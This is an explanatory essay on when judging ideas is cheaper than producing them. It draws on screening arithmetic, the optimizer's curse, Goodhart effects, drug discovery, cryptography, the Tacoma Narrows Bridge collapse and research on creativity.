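A baker is looking for recipes that will sell. Thinking one up takes £1 of her time, baking and selling a trial batch costs £100, and one recipe in 100 turns out to be good. If she tries them all, each recipe costs her £101 and she needs 100 on average to find a good one, so a good recipe costs £10,100. With generation cost *g*, trial cost *e* and share of good ideas *p*, the expected cost of one good idea is

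(g + e) / p

Now her brother reads each recipe first, for £1, and tells her whether to bake it. His reading is a *screen*, meaning a cheap, imperfect check that comes before an expensive one. He is right about 90% of the good recipes and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 recipes, he passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, or 1,080 in all. The baker spends £10,000 on thinking up recipes, £10,000 on his reading and £108,000 on trials. She gets 90 good recipes at about £1,420 each.

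If *s* is the cost of the screen, *q* the share of all ideas that pass it, and *t* its *sensitivity* (the share of good ideas that pass), the expected cost becomes

(g + s + qe) / (pt)

The numerator is the average spending per idea, since only a share *q* of ideas go to trial. The denominator is the chance that an idea is good and passes the screen. Setting the two formulas equal gives the highest price at which a screen still saves money.

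| Screen, at £1 per recipe | Share of recipes that pass | Cost of one good recipe | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | £10,100 | – |
| Coin toss | 50% | £10,400 | Nothing |
| Right 60% of the time | 40.2% | £7,030 | £19 |
| Right 90% of the time | 10.8% | £1,420 | £79 |
| Always right | 1% | £300 | £99 |

A brother who is right only 60% of the time still saves her 30%. She could pay the better judge up to £79 per recipe, even though thinking up a recipe costs her only £1. So checking an idea can be worthwhile even when it costs more than producing one, as long as it costs sufficiently less than the trials it avoids.

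The judge's false passes matter more than his false rejections. Halving his false passes, from 10% of bad recipes to 5%, would cut the cost of a good recipe from £1,420 to about £870. Halving his false rejections would cut it only to about £1,350. When he rejects a good recipe, the baker only has to find another, but a false pass wastes a £100 trial, and bad recipes are so common that most trials go to them.

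But a screen can raise the total cost if ideas are expensive. If each recipe cost £1,000 to think up, a good one would cost £110,000 without a screen and over £112,000 with the 90% judge, even if he worked for nothing. He would save her some trials, but he would also throw away a tenth of the good recipes, which are now expensive to replace. The formula also assumes that a trial always gives the right answer, that all good recipes are equally good, and that she never runs out of recipes. If she had just 100, one of them good, there would be a 10% chance that the judge rejected the only good one.

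### Most of the ideas that pass are still bad

The better judge is right 90% of the time, but only 90 of the 1,080 recipes he passes are good, or 8.3%, because bad recipes outnumber good ones by 99 to 1. A screen multiplies the odds that a recipe is good by the screen's sensitivity divided by its false pass rate. For this judge that is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11. The 60% judge multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so 1.5% of the recipes he passes are good.

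A second judge as good as the first would raise the odds to 9 to 11, or 45%, if the two judges' mistakes were independent. They rarely are, since a bad recipe that sounds delicious will fool most people who read it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

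Adding judges can even make the recommendations worse. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 bad recipes sound plausible. Each judge passes 80% of these, none of the other bad recipes, and 90% of the 100 good ones. One judge then passes 90 good recipes and about 792 bad ones, so 10.2% of the recipes passed are good. A large panel voting by majority would pass all 100 good recipes and all 990 plausible bad ones, which lowers the share to 9.2%. The panel finds more good recipes, but the baker runs more trials for each one. Iyengar derives the general condition under which adding judges makes recommendations worse, and finds that real language-model judges meet it on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

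The baker can tolerate a low share of good recipes as long as she can test them. If she can't, and sells a recipe picked at random from those her brother approves, her chance of selling a good one is at most 8.3%. By Iyengar's formula, it is 5.7% if he reads ten recipes and 8.2% if he reads 40. With 1,000 recipes, there is almost certainly a good one in the pile, but her chance of picking a good one has hardly changed. Similarly, when a small language model answered mathematics problems many times each, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

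Without trials, it may be better not to look for ideas at all. If only 8.3% of the recipes that pass are good, selling one makes money on average only if a good recipe earns more than 11 times what a bad one loses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise argues that when language models write programs, the best number of attempts is zero if code that passes its tests but has hidden bugs does enough harm.

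A pass is also weaker evidence when it comes after many failures, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows for answers to mathematics problems. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half the answers to a problem are right, 99% of those that pass will be correct, but if only one in 1,000 is right, about 9% will be. A long run of failures suggests that right answers to the problem are rare.

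### Picking the best of many

Often the baker has room for only one new product, so she wants to pick the best of *N* recipes rather than get a verdict on every one. The judge's predictive validity is then what matters.

If scores and profits both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, a recipe that scores one standard deviation above average will on average be better than average by the validity times one standard deviation of profit. The top-scoring recipe will usually be well above average, and how far depends on *N*. The expected gain over choosing at random is therefore

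validity × spread × expected maximum of *N* draws

where the spread is the standard deviation of the recipes' profits, and the draws come from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact expression for the last term, which for the maximum is

N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at *x*, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under it that lies below *x*. Any of the *N* draws could be the highest, and a draw of *x* is the highest if the other *N* − 1 all fall below it. The result is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

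If the yearly profits from different recipes have a standard deviation of £1,000, a judge with a validity of 0.65 who picks the best of ten gains the baker about £1,000 a year. A judge with a validity of 0.3 would have to pick from 1,000 recipes to gain her about £970. If each recipe costs £1 to think up and £1 to judge, she spends £20 with the better judge and £2,000 with the other.

In practice, a poor judge can't fully compensate by looking at more ideas. With a validity of 0.3, he would need about four million recipes to match a perfect judge who had ten, and we can't safely assume that the normal curve holds that far from the average. With a validity of 0.16, which Si and colleagues found for reviewers of experts' research proposals, the one he rated highest out of 1,000 would on average be only about half a standard deviation better than a random choice.

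### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) begins with three equally good options. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors, and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options, it is 1.54 standard deviations too high. This is the same number as in the baker's formula, but here choosing gains nothing because the options are equally good.

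The proof for the general case takes a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out:

1. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is truly best.
2. Its true value is no higher than that of the truly best option.
3. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does.
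4. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, or at best right.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more, because the analyst is then more likely to pick the option that is actually best. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this effect because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported.

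An error that affects every option equally does less harm. If the baker's brother has the price of butter wrong, and every recipe uses the same amount, all his estimates are off by the same sum and the ranking doesn't change. Smith and Winkler expect most real estimates to share some errors, which makes the disappointment smaller than if the errors were independent.

The baker can gain from using the brother's estimates even if the recipe she chooses earns less than he predicted. Suppose his estimate of each recipe's profit equals the true figure plus a random error with a standard deviation of about £1,730, which gives his estimates a validity of 0.5. The highest of ten estimates will be about £3,080 above the average recipe's profit. That recipe's real profit will be only about £770 above average, which is £2,310 less than he predicted but still £770 more than she could expect from picking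 at random.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand, by pulling it towards the average for options of that kind. Under the normal assumptions, the baker should multiply the distance between the brother's estimate and the average by 0.25, the square of his validity. That reduces £3,080 to £770, which is right on average.

If she trusts every estimate equally, the adjustment corrects her expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change her choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the brother estimates that one recipe will make £2,000 more than average, and an experienced pastry chef with a validity of 0.8 estimates £1,200 more for another. The adjusted figures are £500 and £768, so she should choose the chef's recipe.

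Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires knowing how good the options tend to be and how large the errors are, and asks where those figures come from. This is a serious problem for a one-off decision, but much less so for a company that has kept the results of thousands of similar trials. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a method of this type reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and in real data from Meta.

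### When selection rewards the judge's errors

With normal errors, considering more candidates always helps a little, but it can stop helping if the judge sometimes makes enormous mistakes. Suppose the brother misplaces a decimal point in one estimate out of 100 and overstates that recipe's profit by anything from £10,000 to £1 million. With ten recipes, there is about a 10% chance that this happens, so the baker still gets most of her £770. With 1,000 recipes, it will happen about ten times, and the recipe with the largest mistake will almost certainly win. Because the mistakes are unrelated to how good the recipes are, the winner will be about average, and she would have done better to stop at ten.

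Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat a candidate's score as its true value plus an independent error, and study the average true value of the candidates that score above a threshold. If the errors are *heavy-tailed* (the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve) and extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, this average falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If large errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal curve, and true values have no upper limit, it rises without limit.

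Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. One scored 16,000 texts that another language model had written, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that its errors are light-tailed. Their hopeful result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they concede that this is probably not true in practice.

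Errors stop being independent when the people producing candidates know how the judge decides. If recipe writers notice that the brother likes anything with sea salt, they will add it to good and bad recipes alike. If this raises his false pass rate from 10% to 50%, the cost of a good recipe rises from £1,420 to about £5,820. At 90% he passes bad recipes as readily as good ones, and the baker would do better without him.

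This is usually called Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies it in programs that learn by trial and error to raise a score. In a wide range of simulated settings, raising the score at first made the program better at its real task, but beyond some point raising it further made the program worse. A baker who only looks at her brother's scores won't notice when she passes that point, so she has to try some of the recipes.

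### Why better tools may not have produced cheaper drugs

Drug companies have to search through enormous numbers of candidates, very few of which would work. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why this search became less efficient while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. But between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug roughly doubled every nine years.

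Scannell and Bosley's model gives every drug candidate two scores: its result in a screen, such as a test on cells or mice, and its result in the final test, ultimately approval by the drug regulator. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation is the screen's predictive validity. A candidate passes the screen if its first score exceeds a threshold, and is good if its second score exceeds another. Testing more candidates lets a company set a stricter threshold for the screen. Scannell and Bosley then calculate what share of the passing candidates are good.

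Over much of the range they examined, raising the validity by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When validity was very low, testing more candidates barely helped. The baker's formula, which measures average gain instead of the share of good candidates, gives similar results for large searches. Raising the validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the gain by 25%, while going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 increases it by 19%. But the same comparison doesn't hold for small searches, because going from 10 candidates to 100 increases the gain by 63%.

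Companies usually put candidates through several screens in a row, but this doesn't fully compensate for poor screens. One set of calculations assumed that a tenth of all candidates were good and set each screen's threshold so that a tenth of all candidates would meet it. A single screen with a validity of 0.9 required about 14 candidates for every good one found. Three screens in a row that each had a correlation of 0.6 with the others and with the final result required 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they passed were good. Adding a second screen could even lower the share of good candidates among those passed, if it mostly repeated the first and predicted the final result poorly. Two tests on mice, for example, may agree because both depend on the same peculiarity of mice.

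Scannell and Bosley used the normal distribution for convenience, and they say that other distributions often gave similar results but sometimes gave different ones. They chose thresholds to suit early research, where few candidates pass and few are good. They say the numbers would be different late in clinical trials, when many of the remaining drugs work.

Scannell and Bosley attribute the rising cost of drugs to the success of the best screens. Once a screen that predicts well leads to a cure, researchers move on to diseases for which they have only poor screens. In the model, a modest fall in average validity could cancel out a huge increase in the number of candidates tested. The model doesn't show that validity fell, which Scannell and Bosley present as a hypothesis. Measuring validity precisely would require giving people large numbers of candidates, including ones that failed in mice.

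Scannell and Bosley advise experienced scientists to trust their own sense of which screens are valid, even if that means testing a tenth as many molecules. That is good advice if the scientists can tell a validity of 0.4 from one of 0.5, but the paper gives no evidence that they can.

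## Why predicting failure takes much of a designer's knowledge

Predicting whether an untried design will fail usually requires much of what its designer knows. For example, a scientist who relies on her own judgment of which drug screens are valid has to foresee how a screen could mislead her. She might realise that mice break down a certain drug much faster than people do, but only if she knows how the drug behaves in both species. She would need the same knowledge to design a better screen.

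### Predicting that a shelf will sag

Suppose a man plans to put up a bookshelf. It will be a pine plank two metres long, 25 centimetres wide and 18 millimetres thick, with a bracket at each end. His neighbour looks at the drawing and tries to predict whether the shelf will fail. She has four things to do:

1. Model how the shelf works. The books push the plank down, the brackets hold up its ends, and screws hold the brackets to the wall.
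2. Think of ways it could break. The plank might sag, the screws might pull out of the plaster, or a child might climb it.
3. Estimate which of these will happen.
4. Judge whether the man can repair the design or has to give it up.

Engineers have a standard formula for the sag of a plank that rests on supports at its ends:

sag = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

Here *w* is the load per metre, *L* the length, *E* the stiffness of the wood, and *I* the plank's width times the cube of its thickness, divided by 12. With 30 kilograms of books per metre and ordinary pine, the plank will sag by about five centimetres. A third bracket in the middle would halve the length between supports. The sag would then fall to about three millimetres at most, because it is proportional to the fourth power of that length. The neighbour can now tell the man that his shelf will fail as drawn. She can also tell him that a third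 bracket will fix it, and in working that out she has designed a better shelf.

Thinking of ways the shelf could break is also a kind of generation. The drawing shows the plank's length and thickness but doesn't list the ways the shelf could fail, so the neighbour has to produce that list. Careful estimates can't make up for a failure she didn't think of. Suppose an engineer lists nine independent ways a pump could fail, correctly gives each a 1% chance, and predicts a 9% chance of failure. If the engineer missed a tenth independent way, with a 60% chance, the true figure is 63%.

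A carpenter uses the same model before anyone sees a drawing. She knows how quickly sag grows with length, so she never considers a two-metre span, and she rules out short screws and thin brackets for similar reasons. The engineer Henry Petroski argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that foreseeing and preventing failure is central to engineering. If he is right, designing includes a lot of evaluation. When checking a design takes a tenth as long as producing it, that may be only because the designer has already rejected most of the options that would have failed.

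A critic needs much of what a designer knows, but not all of it. The neighbour doesn't need to know how to saw a plank or drill into brick, and she can reject the shelf for one fatal fault without looking at the screws. The carpenter has to come up with a design that has no fatal faults. We would need to measure how closely the two skills go together in real people.

### A cipher that its maker can't break

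The cryptographer Bruce Schneier remarked in 1998 that anyone can devise a cipher that he can't break himself. Suppose an amateur uses a secret table to replace each letter of the alphabet with another. A patient reader can break this cipher in an afternoon. About one letter in eight of ordinary English is an E, so the most common letter in a long coded message probably stands for E, and the reader can work out the rest from that. The amateur, who doesn't see this, concludes that his cipher is secure because there are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible tables, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 13 billion years to try them all.

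The amateur's arithmetic was correct, but he had thought of only one way to attack the cipher. Once somebody explains letter frequencies to him, he can confirm that the attack works by watching the message turn into English. Someone who already knew about letter frequencies would have rejected the cipher at once and would never have proposed it.

Professional designers discard weak ciphers in the same way, sometimes for reasons that outsiders don't know. In *differential cryptanalysis*, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Academic researchers published the method around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked at IBM on the American encryption standard of the 1970s, disclosed that its designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen parts of the cipher to resist it. For more than 15 years,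 other cryptographers could study the finished cipher but not the reasons for those choices.

### The work behind AES

AES is a cipher that the United States government adopted as its standard in 2001, and it now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Commenters argued about what AES shows under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post linking to an essay in which Leike proposed using AI systems for alignment research. One said that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and gave the history of cryptography as an example. Christiano answered that there is basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than generating one, and that the same is true of attacks, even though people often make mistakes.

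The other participant then compared the time humanity had spent learning to recognise good ciphers, which includes discovering the attacks a designer has to worry about, with the time it had then spent designing AES. The participant guessed that the design took perhaps 10% as long as the learning, and pointed out that nobody can yet prove AES secure. They added that if somebody did learn how to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial compared with the effort of learning to recognise it.

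The two were comparing different costs. Christiano was talking about the cost of judging one more cipher, and his opponent about the cost of building up the knowledge that lets anyone judge a cipher at all. Suppose that building the knowledge takes *K* years of work, designing a cipher afterwards takes *g*, and judging one takes *v*. A field that starts with nothing and handles *n* ciphers then has a cost ratio of

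(K + ng) / (K + nv)

If *K* is 1,000 and *g* is 100, as the participant's guess would suggest, and *v* is 10, the ratio for the first cipher is 1,100 / 1,010, or about 1.1. For 100 ciphers it is 11,000 / 2,000, or 5.5, and it approaches 10 as the number of ciphers grows. Both sides can therefore be right. Judging one more design in a mature field may take a tenth of the work of producing it, but in a new field the maker and the judge must both acquire the same knowledge first, which is most of the work for either.

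The figure of 10 years for judging a cipher is invented, and for AES it may be far too low. The government chose AES, which two Belgians had designed, through a public contest. Fifteen ciphers entered in 1998, and cryptographers around the world attacked them for about two years. Those attacks probably took more work than designing AES, although they also covered the 14 losers. Experts found weaknesses in one of the losers, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. Christiano seems right about recognising attacks and rejecting weak ciphers. His claim is doubtful for strong ciphers, since two years of failed attacks made it more likely that AES was secure but didn't prove it.

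Some security claims are easier to test than others. Anyone who thinks factoring is hard can publish a large number, such as RSA-250, and see whether anyone factors it. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* classifies the assumptions behind ciphers by how hard they would be to disprove with a public challenge like this. His most outstanding example of a case with no good challenge is efficient block ciphers, such as AES. Anyone judging such a cipher has to rely more on the attacks people have thought to try.

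### The questions Louis XV could have asked

In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), Wentworth argues more broadly that a person with no expertise can't reliably buy it, because he can't tell experts from people who wrongly believe they are experts. He thinks the hard part in most fields is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which already takes expertise. When somebody objected that a person who can't hack can still see whether a particular hack works, Wentworth replied that a good programmer also considers whether other people will be able to understand the code and change it later. A customer who has never maintained a program wouldn't think to ask about that. As with the shelf, the customer can confirm a failure that someone describes to him, but he can't list the possible failures himself.

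Wentworth's main example in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. By Wentworth's account, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children that same year by giving them cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. The king could have paid any price for what the farmer knew, but thousands of healers claimed to offer protection from smallpox, and he had no way to tell which one's method worked.

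But *fire with fire*, an account of early inoculation, reports that the king's cousin, the Duke of Orleans, decided in 1756 to have his son and daughter inoculated. In this older procedure, a doctor deliberately gave a patient smallpox itself, usually in a milder form. The duke asked Louis for permission, and Louis would neither approve nor forbid it. So by 1774 the king had known for 18 years about a protection that worked, and members of his own family had used it.

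The farmer also had no model of the disease. According to *The Great Inoculator* in the London Review of Books, it was common folk knowledge in the 18th century that milkmaids often caught cowpox and rarely caught smallpox. The physician Edward Jenner, who knew this too, gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox in 1796 and then exposed him to smallpox repeatedly over the following months. The boy stayed well. A king could have ordered the same test without understanding why cowpox gave protection, but he would have needed a reason to test it before the thousands of other supposed remedies. The example supports Wentworth's claim about knowing what to ask, but not the stronger claim that only an expert could have judged the answer.

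Wentworth makes a better argument in the same essay, that learning how something works is an investment. A researcher who tests a random molecule and finds that it doesn't cure cancer has learned almost nothing else. If she finds out how one signal between cells leads to cancer, that knowledge informs every later test. It can help her invent a treatment or see why someone else's won't work. This knowledge corresponds to the *K* that cryptographers had to acquire before they could design or judge AES.

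### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell into the water four months later. The famous film of the collapse exists largely because engineers were already watching the bridge closely. Petroski (1991) explains in *Still Twisting* that it had been swaying for months.

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had first designed a suspension bridge with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the road deck. He estimated it would cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, offered a design for about $7 million with solid girders only eight feet deep. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*, the state adopted Moisseiff's changes over Eldridge's objections because it needed federal money and the federal government wouldn't pay for the more expensive bridge. The dimensions in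 the table come from the state transport department's (WSDOT's) *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

| Bridge | Main span | Depth of stiffening | Span divided by depth | Width | Span divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 168 | 90 ft | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 209 | 74 ft | 31 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma | 2,600 ft | 25 ft | 104 | 39 ft | 67 |
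| Tacoma as built (1940) | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 350 | 39 ft | 72 |

Moisseiff relied on *deflection theory*, which describes how the cables and the deck carry a load together. A washing line hung with wet blankets hardly moves when a bird lands on it, while an empty line dips. Similarly, the weight of a long bridge pulls its cables tight and makes them hard to push out of shape. The Tacoma bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in its cables, so traffic could change their shape only a little. Moisseiff concluded that a long, heavy bridge needs very little extra stiffening. The theory had a good record. *Engineers of Dreams*, a Wilson Quarterly review of Petroski's book of the same name, credits it with saving the builder of the George Washington Bridge millions of dollars in steel.

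The theory treated wind as a steady force that pushes the deck sideways, and left out how the deck's motion changes the wind's force on it. When a flat deck tilts, the air lifts one edge. The deck springs back past level, and the air then pushes it the other way. If each swing takes more energy from the wind than the bridge loses through friction, the swings grow. If each swing is 1% larger than the last, the motion is about 145 times as large after 500 swings. A wind can destroy a deck in this way even if the deck could easily withstand it as a steady push.

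Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938. They said that they hadn't had time to check the stresses and had full confidence in Moisseiff. They considered whether the bridge was too narrow for its length and concluded that this feature "should give no concern". They reasoned that the only limit on narrowness is how far the deck can move sideways in the wind without frightening drivers. They argued in general terms that a narrow bridge can be as stiff sideways as a wider one if its cables hang in a shallower curve and the bridge's own weight pulls them tighter. They thought the span could safely have been even longer. Their reasoning was sound within the theory, but they didn't consider whether the deck might start to twist.

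Another reviewer, T. L. Condron (STRUCTURE magazine spells his name Condon), came closer to a warning. He wrote that he wasn't qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge, but he noticed that this one was unusually narrow for its span and recommended that the state seriously consider widening it before signing a contract. He was judging from precedent, without knowing the mechanism that later destroyed the bridge. But this was much milder than an objection, since he also called the design "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness". Moisseiff's design also departed from precedent more in its depth than in its width. It more than tripled the ratio of span to depth, while Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow for its length.

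Others did object to the design. WSDOT reports that Eldridge and his colleagues protested against the solid girders, which he called "sails". A field engineer for the federal agency that helped pay for the bridge refused to sign off on it because he thought the design was faulty, but his superiors overruled him. According to Peninsula Daily News, an Oregon bridge designer named Dexter Smith told a conference in the spring of 1940 that the bridge would collapse in winds of 40 miles per hour under certain conditions, and the audience shouted at him to get out. This would be the most impressive prediction, but the evidence for it is a single column in a regional newspaper.

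Even Eldridge, who knew that the girders were a bad idea, didn't foresee the collapse. After the bridge opened and began to bounce, he told a newspaper that the motion wasn't dangerous and didn't affect the span's strength.

In 1938, engineers could have imagined the failure. WSDOT counts ten suspension bridges that wind wrecked or seriously damaged between 1818 and 1889, and STRUCTURE magazine notes that engineers could have read about several of them in the literature available then. A reviewer who started from those wrecks rather than from theory would have had a reason to list violent motion in the wind as a possible failure. But few engineers could have worked out whether it would happen to this bridge. The federal investigators, who included Othmar Ammann and the aerodynamics expert Theodore von Kármán, reported in 1941 that the bridge had been too flexible and that its deck and girders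 had acted like an aircraft wing. They blamed no one person and found that the profession as a whole understood such forces poorly.

Contractors were better at predicting failure in another part of the same bridge. When the state asked for bids on the underwater piers that a second New York firm had designed, they protested that nobody could build them, and the state went back to Eldridge's piers. The contractors could easily think of what might go wrong because they did this kind of work for a living.

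### Trying to repair a bridge that already sways

By the summer of 1940 everyone could see that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved too much, but it was unclear whether anyone could fix it. Engineers installed hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers and ran diagonal ties from the cables to the girders, but the deck kept moving. They also tied the side spans to concrete blocks on the ground, but the ties snapped in the first windstorm. Leon Moisseiff, the bridge's designer, had seen smaller movements on two of his other bridges and apparently had no suggestions.

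Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in a wind tunnel. He recommended either drilling holes in the girders to let the wind through or adding curved plates to their sides so the wind wouldn't hit a flat surface. The state chose the plates and had ordered the steel by early November. On 7 November the deck began to twist, and most of the main span had fallen by shortly after 11 that morning, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*.

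Farquharson had been asked to judge a finished bridge, but to say whether it could be saved he had to design changes to it. Nobody knows whether the plates would have worked. Swaying didn't always destroy a bridge, though. *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse*, in Invention & Technology, is about the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, another slender bridge, which opened in 1939 and was one of the two on which Moisseiff had seen movement.

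### Judging without a model

A judge doesn't need a model when she can see the outcome that matters. Jenner could see that the boy was well, and anyone can see that a bridge has fallen. But people often see less conclusive signs before the outcome. Drivers at Tacoma watched oncoming cars disappear behind waves in the road, and many crossed the bridge for the thrill. Deciding whether those waves were dangerous took knowledge that even Eldridge lacked.

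Records of similar cases can also replace a model. In the 1720s James Jurin, a London physician, collected figures on smallpox inoculation and found that about one in 50 people died after it, while smallpox caused about one in 14 of all deaths in the city. Louis XV could have compared these figures without knowing what smallpox was. The first person to try inoculation could not have done so, because the figures come from people who had already been inoculated.

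Nobody had built a bridge as slender as the one at Tacoma, so there was no record of how such bridges performed. A reviewer could still have compared it with the nearest cases in a few minutes, using only division. Its span was 350 times the depth of its girders, and the next highest ratio in the table was 209. That made the design unusual, but not necessarily bad. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, its span was nearly twice the previous record, and it still stands. Reviewers who rejected every design so far beyond precedent would have rejected that one too. Reviewers at Tacoma could instead have asked for more evidence, such as tests on a model like Farquharson's, before the state committed to a $6.4 million bridge.

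## Whether good judges and good makers are the same people

If predicting failure requires much of a designer's knowledge, people who produce good ideas should also tend to judge ideas well. Psychologists have mostly looked for this link in small, everyday ideas, where it is weak.

### A weak correlation

*Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combined 96 results from 20 studies with 3,019 participants. The average correlation between skill at producing ideas and skill at judging them was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). If both skills follow a normal curve, about 54% of people who are above average at one would be above average at the other, compared with 50% if the skills were unrelated.

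The studies measured idea generation with tests of *divergent thinking*, in which people give many answers to an open question. In the Uses task, they list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. In Instances, they list things that share a property, such as being round. In Line Meanings, they suggest what an abstract drawing could represent, and in Consequences, they suggest what would follow from some change, such as a rise in sea level. Researchers count the answers or score their originality.

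Researchers measure judgment by asking people to rate ideas and comparing the ratings with an answer key. In *Idea evaluation* (Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford, 2007), 181 undergraduates played managers at an advertising agency and rated the originality of six teams' campaigns. Three psychologists had already rated the ideas behind the campaigns, giving the most original ones an average of 4.7 out of 5 and the least original 1.2. Accuracy therefore meant agreeing with the psychologists about originality, and nobody ran the campaigns to see which sold the most.

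The true correlation may be higher than 0.13, because noisy tests lower the observed correlation. If each test correlates only 0.6 with a repeat of itself, an observed correlation of 0.13 implies a true one of about 0.22. Noise is plausible, since *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found many different tests of judgment and no agreement on how to measure it.

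These tests also leave out most of the knowledge that ought to link the two skills. A carpenter knows more about wood than other people do, which helps her both design a shelf and predict whether one will sag, but nearly everyone knows enough about bricks for these tests. A weak correlation on them is therefore little evidence about work that requires expertise, such as designing bridges.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that producing and judging ideas use the same mental process. Intelligent or conscientious people may do better on both tests, as they would on most tests. Guo and colleagues also found a stronger link when people rated their own ideas than when they rated other people's. This may be partly because someone whose ideas range from dull to brilliant can rank them more easily than someone whose ideas are all equally dull. The link was also weaker when researchers used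 the Uses task to measure divergent thinking, but stronger when people judged ideas from that task.

*Semantic memory and creative evaluation* (2025) looked more directly for the processes behind generating and judging ideas. Its 106 participants judged how closely concepts were related, and the researchers used the answers to map each person's network of associations. People with broadly connected networks and few tight clusters had more original ideas. A different feature, how integrated and efficient the network was, predicted how original people thought their own ideas were. This hints that the processes are separate, but the second finding concerns how highly people rated their ideas, not how accurately.

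### Evaluators who start proposing ideas

Judging ideas may also help people produce them. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, a study in *Management Science*, examined 185,681 ideas that employees of a large manufacturer proposed or evaluated between 2004 and 2018. A typical idea was a way of cutting metal sheets with less waste. Employees who evaluated ideas proposed more than twice as many per year as those who didn't, and their ideas were worth more on average. But evaluators tended to be senior, and the firm tended to pick people with good records of proposing ideas, so this comparison can't show that evaluating helped.

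The study therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. It included only evaluators and compared their behaviour before and after they evaluated something. Suppose Anna proposes an idea on 0.5% of ordinary days and 1.5% of the days when she evaluates, a rise of one percentage point. Over the same days, the rate among colleagues who aren't evaluating rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, perhaps because a new product has prompted more suggestions from everyone. The researchers would subtract that 0.1 point and attribute the remaining 0.9 to evaluation.

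Employees were about three times as likely (205% more likely) to propose an idea on the day they evaluated one as on the day before. Most still proposed nothing, since the usual daily chance was only about one in 200. Compared with the day before the evaluation, the chance was 40% higher one day after it and about 30% higher on each of the next two days. It returned to normal after roughly two weeks. The chance had not been rising before the evaluation; an earlier rise would have suggested some other cause.

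The same-day figure probably overstates the effect, because an evaluator who has already logged in may submit an idea she had been saving. That explanation works less well for the following days, when she would have to log in again. The researchers also warn that the firm didn't assign evaluations at random, so they can't completely rule out other causes.

Among ideas that the firm accepted, those that evaluators proposed within a week of evaluating were 19% more valuable than their other ideas, but no more novel. The exact percentage isn't reliable, because most accepted ideas had a recorded value of zero and the researchers added one to every value before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, this method can give a different percentage if the values are in cents instead of euros. The direction of the result is more convincing, since ideas that followed an evaluation were less likely to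 have a value of zero (61%, compared with 72% of the others) and more likely to be among the best 1% of the year.

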